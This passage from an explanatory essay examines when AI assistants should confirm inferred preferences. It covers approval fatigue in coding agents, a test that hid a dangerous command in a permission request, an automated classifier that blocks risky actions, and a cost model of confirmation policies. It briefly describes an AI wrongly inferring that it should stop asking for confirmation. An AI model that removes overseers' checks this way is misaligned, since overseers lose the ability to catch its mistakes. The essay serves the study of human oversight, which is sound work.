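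A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% when a second model predicted which requests would cause trouble and signalled when it should ask. This comparison somewhat favours the small model, because a similar predictor had selected the benchmark's requests and decided what counted as right. All these models are much less capable than today's, but models also seldom queried impossible maths problems in more recent tests by Lachenmaier and colleagues, which suggests that the habit persisted for some time. The benchmark also tests only whether a model notices missing information, not whether it questions a lesson it has already inferred.

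### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents that write code or run commands have the opposite problem of constantly asking for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

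Some of that decline may reflect which testers were still clicking after 50 requests, and the testers weren't risking their own files. They were also judging commands rather than restated preferences. But if overseers' attention fell by the same amount, fifty trivial questions would lower the value of the household assistant's next serious question from 1.7 to 0.5. If c includes only the seconds each question takes, it leaves out this loss of 1.2.

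People can also turn off the questions altogether, which makes d zero for them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests turned off.

Anthropic's solution was an automated classifier that reviews each action, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic was promoting its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very large. A similar classifier could flag a bleach answer without a warning as dangerous. That could help an assistant decide which inferences to ask about, but the overseer would still have to answer, because the classifier couldn't determine what the overseer had meant by three thumbs-downs.

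### Which inferences to confirm, and when

People may want different amounts of confirmation. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents adapt to people's ways of working. Three of its 31 settings describe users who want to approve every action, users who prefer one approval for a group of related actions, and users who want the agent to proceed without asking. A language model played the users and revealed each preference only through its behaviour, for example by acting impatient when asked to confirm.

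Four agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, did the tasks with and without an earlier conversation from which they could infer the user's preference. Across all the settings, the earlier conversation raised their average score for matching that preference from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. Since the users were simulated, this doesn't show how many real people want each kind of confirmation.

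An AI should be especially careful about inferring that someone doesn't want to be asked to confirm. If it wrongly takes one impatient reply to mean "stop asking", it removes the check that would have exposed the mistake. The overseer's wishes also shouldn't be the only factor in whether the AI confirms, because the overseer bears c, but in the bleach example the reader bears most of L.

Explicit instructions usually need less confirmation than inferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's preferences. In the rule, p is normally lower for "put the instructions first"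 than for a lesson inferred from clicks.

An AI can confirm each inference as it makes it, collect several for periodic review, or ask only before a high-stakes action. The best choice depends on how the timing affects the overseer's attention. In an example with invented numbers, an assistant makes 100 inferences in a month, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. A mistake would do 5 units of harm for 90 of the inferences and 50 units for the other ten. Interrupting the overseer with a question counts as 2 units of harm, and having them read one line of a list counts as 0.1. Overseers catch 60% of mistakes when questions are rare, 20% when they get 100 questions, and 40% when they review a monthly list, though by then half the harm has happened.

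| Policy | Loss avoided | Cost of asking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every inference immediately | 38 | 200 | −162 |
| List all 100 for monthly review | 38 | 10 | +28 |
| Confirm only the ten serious ones, before acting on them | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Confirm the ten serious ones and list the other 90 | 78 | 29 | +49 |

Confirming every inference does worst. It also avoids less loss than asking only about the ten serious inferences, because the trivial questions leave people with less attention for the serious ones.

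There is some evidence that people look more closely at a group of decisions than at single ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, so this doesn't prove that they review plans more carefully. A long list of lessons could become tedious to review, so the assistant should keep it short. If it waits to apply the lessons until the overseer has seen them, wrong ones do no harm in the meantime, but right ones take longer to help.

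Asking only before high-stakes actions depends on the assistant recognising which actions are high-stakes. If it spotted only five of the ten serious inferences, the net gain would fall from 40 to 20. With a monthly list for everything else, the total net gain would still be 38.5, because the overseer would find some of the other five on the list.
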